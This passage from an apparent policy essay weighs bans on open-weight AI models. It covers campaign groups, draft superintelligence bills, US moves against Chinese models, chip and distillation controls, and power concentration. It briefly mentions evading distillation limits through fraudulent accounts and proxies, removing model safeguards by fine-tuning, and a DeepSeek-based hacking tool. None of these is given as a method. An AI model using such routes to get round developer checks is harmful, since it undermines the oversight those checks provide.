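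He took reports that Meta was moving towards closed models as a sign that the industry now considers the dangers real. But a company may also keep its weights private to charge for access. Meta has not abandoned open release either, since it later published the weights of Muse Glimmer and signed the July 2026 industry letter.

### Two appeals that leave out open weights

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute organised the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The Statement is a couple of sentences long and doesn't mention model weights. The prohibition would apply whether or not a developer published them. Someone could sign the Statement and still support the open release of a less capable model, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

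The letter "Pacing the Frontier" was published on 28 July 2026. Willison reports that 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Jack Clark. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to Willison, they worry about the combination of intense competition and AI systems that speed up AI research.

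Their central request is for the means to slow development, not for an immediate slowdown, and it doesn't mention open weights. Open weights could still matter to it, because a government could watch automated research at a few large companies but would struggle to notice someone doing such research with a downloaded model. This gap in oversight is fairly small for now, because TrainExplorer worked on small models and frontier development needs thousands of chips. It would grow if open models could make important discoveries with little computing power.

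A coalition against superintelligence has good reasons to avoid the subject of open weights, including disagreement among its members. OpenAI signed the industry letter in favour of open weights, while its chief scientist signed "Pacing the Frontier". If "Pacing the Frontier" had also called for restrictions on open release, some of the employees who signed it would probably have refused.

The campaigns also appeal to people who distrust large AI companies, and some of those people value open weights for the same reason. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander writes that open weights could decide whether people live as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs", because they are the only way a user can truly own an AI. A group that wanted to ban open weights would have to explain why it is safer to leave the best models with a few companies. Stop AI can answer that those companies should not have the models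 either, but a group that wants only licensing has a harder time answering the objection.

Strategy is another reason. ControlAI's *Designing the DIP* says an effective plan has to address the entire problem instead of "limited components". If governments prevent anyone from building superintelligence, nobody will have superintelligent weights to publish. This logic is sound for superintelligence but leaves out the pandemic and hacking risks of weaker models.

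Silence also hurts the campaigns, because supporters of open weights already suspect the safety movement of wanting a ban. Alexander advises campaigners to support good policies even if they incidentally harm open weights, and to admit the harm without treating it as a selling point. By that standard, PauseAI and ControlAI should say whether the approvals and licences they want would apply to published weights. A clear answer might lose them some supporters, but developers and lawmakers can't judge the proposals properly without one.

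### What the campaigns have changed

The clearest evidence of influence comes from Britain, where ControlAI wrote a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* says that the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg helped draft it, and Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that Alex Sobel, a Labour member of parliament, introduced it. The bill would create criminal offences, restrict the precursors of superintelligence, and require the government to seek a global ban on developing, deploying and operating such systems. A ban on operation could also apply to someone who ran a downloaded superintelligence.

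ControlAI has got its own text before Parliament, but it has not changed the law. Sobel introduced the text as a private member's bill, and Out-Law notes that such bills very rarely pass, because they lack parliamentary time and government support.

ControlAI also says that more than 20 British parliamentarians publicly backed its campaign in under three months, over a third of those it had briefed, which implies about 60 briefings. This is a good result for a small group, though lawmakers who agree to a briefing may be more sympathetic than the rest. The supporters endorsed binding rules for the most powerful AI, which does not necessarily mean they support limits on open weights.

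In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a similar ban. Their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. ControlAI says it is working with legislators outside Britain on bans like Sobel's, but this doesn't show that the group shaped the American bill.

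The American bill's definition of superintelligence could affect open weights, although the bill's summary doesn't mention them. The definition includes any system that "can easily be modified" to match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks. If a developer published a model below this level and someone later found an easy way to fine-tune it past the limit, the model might become illegal after its release. The agency would supervise the destruction of superintelligent systems, but it could not destroy every downloaded copy. A cautious developer might decide not to publish at all. Out-Law thought the bill was unlikely to advance because it conflicts with the Trump administration's support for AI development and Republicans control Congress.

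PauseAI has no comparable success on record. The Longterm Wiki lists no policy wins for the group, though it is a weak source and could have missed some. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, the group says it spent less than $600,000 over three years while working in more than 15 countries. For a campaign spending less than $200,000 a year, the lack of a law is weak evidence about whether protest can work.

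The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter drew far more attention, but The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* concludes that the letter did not affect the industry's pace. The letter may still have helped the movement grow, since it gave PauseAI its name.

There is even less evidence that campaigns have changed a company's decision to publish weights. Meta's reported turn towards closed models is the obvious candidate, but Mawyer himself writes that it would be "unserious" to claim credit for it. Showing influence would require internal documents, statements from the decision-makers, or a change that followed a specific demand and had no obvious commercial motive.

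The strongest official pressure on open weights has come from outside the pause and stop campaigns. The Decoder's *Banning open source AI models* describes a report commissioned by the US government that suggested outlawing the publication of open models, with prison sentences if necessary. The report came out in early 2024, and that summer NTIA chose monitoring instead. US officials reportedly considered a ban in July 2026, but it was aimed at Chinese models, not at superintelligence.

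Other commentators have since asked for restrictions more directly than PauseAI or ControlAI. Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that mandatory safety reviews need to be backed by a ban on models that fail, including open ones. Hard-line opponents want more than this, since a model that passed could still be published, but the argument does address the question that PauseAI's proposal leaves unanswered.

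## Whether a ban could be enforced and what it would cost

A government that wants to keep dangerous open models out of circulation can ban developers from publishing the weights, ban people from using them, or prevent anyone from training such models. Each option restricts different people and leaves different gaps. In 2026, American officials argued mostly about bans on use, because the most capable open models were Chinese and no American law could stop their release.

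### Forbidding publication

A ban on publication has to bind only the few developers who can train a near-frontier model and the few sites that distribute weights. An American company with staff, offices and investors could hardly ignore one. Ben Brooks, in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), writes that members of Congress have repeatedly proposed licensing only low-risk frontier models for open release. He says these proposals would make it a crime to upload, or even download, other models.

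An employee could still leak the weights, or someone could post them anonymously. Hugging Face could delete every exact copy it found, but it would have more trouble recognising copies that people had altered and renamed.

The larger gap in enforcement is abroad, because an American ban would stop Meta, Nvidia and Reflection AI from publishing weights, but not Moonshot or Z.ai. Since the Chinese models are more capable, the ban would remove little of the present danger. It would matter more if an American company were about to publish a model well ahead of the Chinese ones.

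China could close more of the gap than the United States, and its draft export controls would give it the power to do so. To justify them, the commerce ministry cites, much as Western critics do, the risk that non-state actors could use the technology to attack critical infrastructure. But according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, the draft exempts open-source technology already in the public domain and promises streamlined procedures, such as automatic licensing, for other open-source exports. If the licences are automatic, the controls will stop very little. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is letting open releases continue while making clear that it can stop them.

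If China and the United States both banned publication, the remaining open developers would be further from the frontier, but they could still build on every earlier open model from either country.

### Forbidding use of Chinese models

Many American companies already use Chinese open models. In August 2026, 60% of the American traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, according to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026). The true share may be higher, because this figure excludes models that companies run on their own machines.

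The Commerce Department reportedly drafted rules to keep Chinese open models out of American supply chains as early as summer 2025, but advisers who preferred lighter regulation blocked them. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow motion ban on Chinese AI models* says that the release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 and changes of staff in the White House helped supporters of restrictions regain influence. They had several options:

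- The Commerce Department could put Chinese developers on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American goods and technology to the organisations named on it.
- Agencies could issue security warnings about the models.
- The president could order American hosting companies to guarantee the security of Chinese models and accept liability for any breach.

None of these had produced a general ban by late November. In June the US government was holding off on adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, according to Malay Mail's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026). A White House framework for testing frontier models explicitly exempts open models once developers have released them, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). An order barring DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' systems became public in October.

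On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published the results of a seven-month joint investigation. Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that their chairmen want to keep all Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The administration was meanwhile considering a milder measure that would make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters story, says that officials had not so far restricted or punished Chinese AI companies.

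An Entity List designation would probably achieve little. A source told Axios (*The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, 2026) that listing Chinese laboratories would effectively cut off American access without a licence. But Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, is already on the list, and The Straits Times reports that Z.ai offers its products through Amazon's cloud service. Zhipu has also continued to train and publish new models since it was listed.

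A direct ban on use would be easiest to enforce against cloud companies, which are few and keep records, and much harder to enforce against companies that run the weights privately. The House chairmen point out that people can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. Cursor's coding model Composer 2, for instance, is a modified version of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and customers could use it without knowing they were relying on a Chinese model.

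Legitimate companies may respond to pressure even without a ban. Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. This supports Amodei's objection, in Anthropic's reply to the industry letter, that a ban on business use would restrict the wrong people.

The House chairmen cite an example that supports his argument better than theirs. In late September and early October, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A law against American companies using DeepSeek would not have prevented this. Restrictions on hosting could inconvenience criminals who have no servers of their own, but those criminals could use a foreign host.

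A ban on use makes more sense as a remedy for dependence. The chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen think Beijing wants American companies to rely on its models in the same way. Someone could accept that argument without believing any current model is dangerous, so support for a ban on Chinese models is not evidence of support for the hard-line position.

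A ban on open models would help companies that sell access to closed ones. Lawfare relays a claim from an anonymous Axios source that leading American AI companies or their allies lobby for such a ban. One unnamed source is weak evidence, and Anthropic denies ever having advocated a ban.

### Preventing training

Controls on training take effect before there are any weights to publish. They apply to chip makers, data centres and developers with large clusters. Amodei supports one such control, restrictions on selling powerful chips to China, though his main reason has little to do with open weights. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build better AI than the United States has and use it for military superiority or repression. He notes that the most dangerous model might be one China trained in secret and gave only to its army and security service. Chip controls would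 hinder that model too, and he thinks they would also indirectly reduce the risk of misuse by making it harder to train powerful models beyond the reach of American law.

Chinese companies have found ways around these controls. A House panel accused China of using "sophisticated smuggling networks" (Pearson, *China Gets Restricted AI Chips Via Smuggling, House Panel Says*, 2026). Companies based in China could not buy the best American chips, but they could rent time on them in Malaysia or Singapore, apparently legally (The National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026).

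In November, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) issued a rule to close that route. The rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence for advanced chips destined for any data centre worldwide that gives a company based in China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this amount equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips.

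The limit would hinder frontier training much more than smaller projects. At half their top speed, 750 H100s perform about 3.7 × 10^17 operations a second. They could repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1 in roughly four months, but would need more than eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP. A company could try to rent chips in several places, though the rule counts linked data centres together.

Distillation gives a developer with few chips another way to catch up, because training on a stronger model's answers takes much less computation than developing the same abilities from scratch. Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*. The House chairmen say federal investigations found developers using fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which disguise where requests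 come from. Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier but not past it.

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since made distillation harder by stopping users from editing the conversation history they send to Claude. Such measures are unlikely to stop distillation entirely. A question asked to train another model can look just like an ordinary one, so a company has to look for patterns across many accounts. Legal limits face a similar problem, because developers also use distillation for legitimate purposes. In its industry letter, Microsoft asks lawmakers to target unlawful extraction without restricting distillation itself.

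Limits on distillation also depend on the strongest models staying closed. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can generate as many answers as they like, and the developer has no account to suspend. This creates a problem for the House committees, which want a national programme to build American open-weight models, with "lawful access" to American frontier models for training them. If the programme succeeded, Chinese developers could distil the resulting models freely.

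On the evidence so far, China remains close behind despite controls on chips and distillation. In September an American developer, which the House chairmen do not name, reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview could five months earlier. The chairmen conclude that nobody can assume a safe six-month lead in hacking any longer. But five months is within AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months, so the report is better evidence that the usual lag held through a large jump in capability than that China has suddenly caught up.

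If China refuses to stop training, American controls can slow its developers but not halt them. The controls also leave American companies free to train more capable models, which is the danger MIRI cares about most. A worldwide halt would address that danger, but it would require the chip monitoring that MIRI proposes.

### Brooks's case for openness at the frontier

A ban would mostly hurt people who were never going to misuse a model. Brooks wrote in his AI Frontiers commentary that OpenAI and Meta were both moving toward publishing weaker models and keeping their best ones closed. He fears this will lead to "digital feudalism", in which workers, small businesses and public agencies have to rent the tools they work with from a few companies.

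He thinks people need frontier weights for three reasons. Auditors can look for hidden faults before a business relies on a model. Specialists can adapt it to their own field, as they had done with Alibaba's Qwen, which had more than 160,000 published derivatives by August 2025. And users can keep confidential information on their own machines instead of trusting a provider's promises.

Brooks also argues that uncertain rules hurt open developers most. A closed company can comply with a licensing or liability law by monitoring its customers, but an open developer doesn't control the copies of its model and cannot know what a court will hold it responsible for. He therefore wants governments to permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only on strong evidence of a risk that cannot be reduced by cheaper measures, such as screening by DNA companies and repairs by software makers.

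He wrote that the best models gave malicious people only negligible advantages, a premise that the hacking results of 2026 make hard to maintain. His argument about dependence doesn't rely on that premise, but it does assume that users need frontier models. A ban on near-frontier releases would do little harm to a hospital that can summarise its records with a year-old open model, but a lot of harm to one competing with hospitals whose closed models make far better diagnoses.

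Competition gives AI buyers cheaper options. Uren reports that the House committees found American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. At that extreme, a company that spends $100,000 a year on a Chinese model would pay $3 million for the same number of tokens from an American one. The typical difference is smaller, and a better model may need fewer tokens or attempts. Some of the saving may also be temporary, since the House chairmen say that state funds and subsidised computing let Chinese developers sustain heavy losses.

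Open weights can create dependence too. A company that builds on Qwen relies on Alibaba and the Chinese government for the next version. But it can keep using the version it has, whereas customers of a closed model can suddenly lose access.

The privacy benefit is real but limited. Airbnb says it runs Chinese models only through approved American providers. This keeps its data away from the Chinese developers, but another company still handles it. Only users who run a model on their own hardware avoid trusting a provider, and few can afford to do that with the largest models.

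How much a ban would hinder safety research depends on which models it covers. One of Greenblatt's readers suggested that researchers who mostly study small models could continue if those stayed legal. But they could no longer check independently whether findings from small models hold for frontier models, where mistakes may matter most.

### Concentration of power

Supporters of open weights have a more serious objection than higher prices, which is that a ban could let a government control millions of people through a handful of companies. If AI comes to do much of a society's work, whoever runs the best models can watch that work, set its terms and refuse to serve people they dislike. No official could shut off downloaded models the way the Commerce Department's demand shut off two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

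Such power might also be permanent. Earlier dictators needed soldiers, clerks and informers, who could turn against them, but a ruler with obedient and capable AI might not need them. Opponents of open release base much of their case on irreversible harm, so they have to count this harm as well.

Open weights protect people's everyday independence much better than they would protect anyone from a government or company that controlled a superintelligence. Someone with a good model and 16 chips depends less on large AI companies, but cannot match a company with a better model and 100,000 chips.

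Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse parts of their agreement, including centralised computing, monitored training and the tracking of researchers. They reply that the current path carries a far greater risk of authoritarianism. They argue that if a private company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, perhaps one to ten people will control the most powerful technology in the world, and there will be few ways to stop them from making their rule permanent. A halt would give governments time to create institutions that could prevent this.

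They assume in their reply that somebody might make a superintelligence obedient, which MIRI considers unlikely. They also assume that their suggested safeguards, such as international control, narrow legal powers and transparency, would hold for decades. That is a lot to expect of an agreement that only two governments, one of them a one-party state, would run at first.

More importantly, Scher and colleagues compare a halt with an unrestricted race, and a ban on publishing weights is neither. Closed companies would keep building stronger models while everyone else lost open models as a fallback. Only opponents of open release who would also stop those companies can use this reply.

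Mowshowitz warns on thezvi that governments unable to control dangerous models will control people instead, and this warning applies to publication alone. He quotes Dave Kasten, who says the American security establishment will never let private individuals pose threats on the scale of a hostile state.

The numbers support Mowshowitz's argument. A government would have to watch perhaps a few dozen developers to enforce a ban on publication, but it may have to watch millions of users to control dangerous models that have been downloaded. But his argument assumes that other countries don't publish equally dangerous models. If they do, people get the surveillance without having had the open models. It also assumes that training stays expensive. If a small group could one day train a dangerous model on ordinary hardware, enforcing the ban would itself require the surveillance he wants to avoid.

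Mowshowitz also assumes that governments would turn to surveillance because of danger from the public. Some governments want to watch their citizens regardless, and closed models would help them do it. People living under those governments might benefit more from a private copy of a good model than from the protection he expects from withholding it.

### Alternatives that keep some of the benefits

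Governments could set conditions for access to their markets without singling out Chinese or open models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests allowing models onto the American market only if they pass tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss-of-control risks. Developers who want American customers would have a reason to comply wherever they were based. A model that failed could still circulate elsewhere, but a developer who tested it before publishing might decide not to release it.

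Brooks would accept part of this. He says governments could, if necessary, require outside evaluations of frontier models before release and make developers document their decision to publish. He does not say that a bad result should automatically block a release, which Amodei and most hard-line opponents would consider essential.

Mowshowitz relays Neil Chowdhury's suggestion that companies give outside researchers supervised "white-box" access to unpublished weights, which would let them examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. As with the Centre for Future Generations' proposed sandbox, researchers would never hold the weights. They could send in experiments, record what happens inside the model, fine-tune a copy and take away only the results. Mowshowitz warns that the weights might still leak, but considers this a better trade-off than publishing dangerous ones. He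 rules out sending researchers download links, which is how Meta shared LLaMA-1.

This could replace much of the research that people now do with open weights, such as looking for signs of deception or testing how easily fine-tuning removes a safeguard. Researchers would not be fully independent, because the company could turn away its critics or forbid embarrassing experiments. OpenAI, for example, did not let the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident examine the effectiveness of its safeguards. A government institute or a group of universities could run the machines and choose the projects instead, although this would add another possible source of leaks.

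Researchers also need old models to remain available so that other teams can repeat their experiments. If a company retires a model to free its chips, nobody can repeat experiments on it unless the rules require the company to keep a working copy. Any application process will exclude some people who would have found something useful, including amateurs who couldn't have explained in advance what they were looking for.

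Hospitals that want to keep patient records on their own machines and companies that want to build competing products need weights of their own, so supervised access would not help them. Older and smaller open models could serve many of them, but those that need frontier performance would have to give up either the privacy or the performance.
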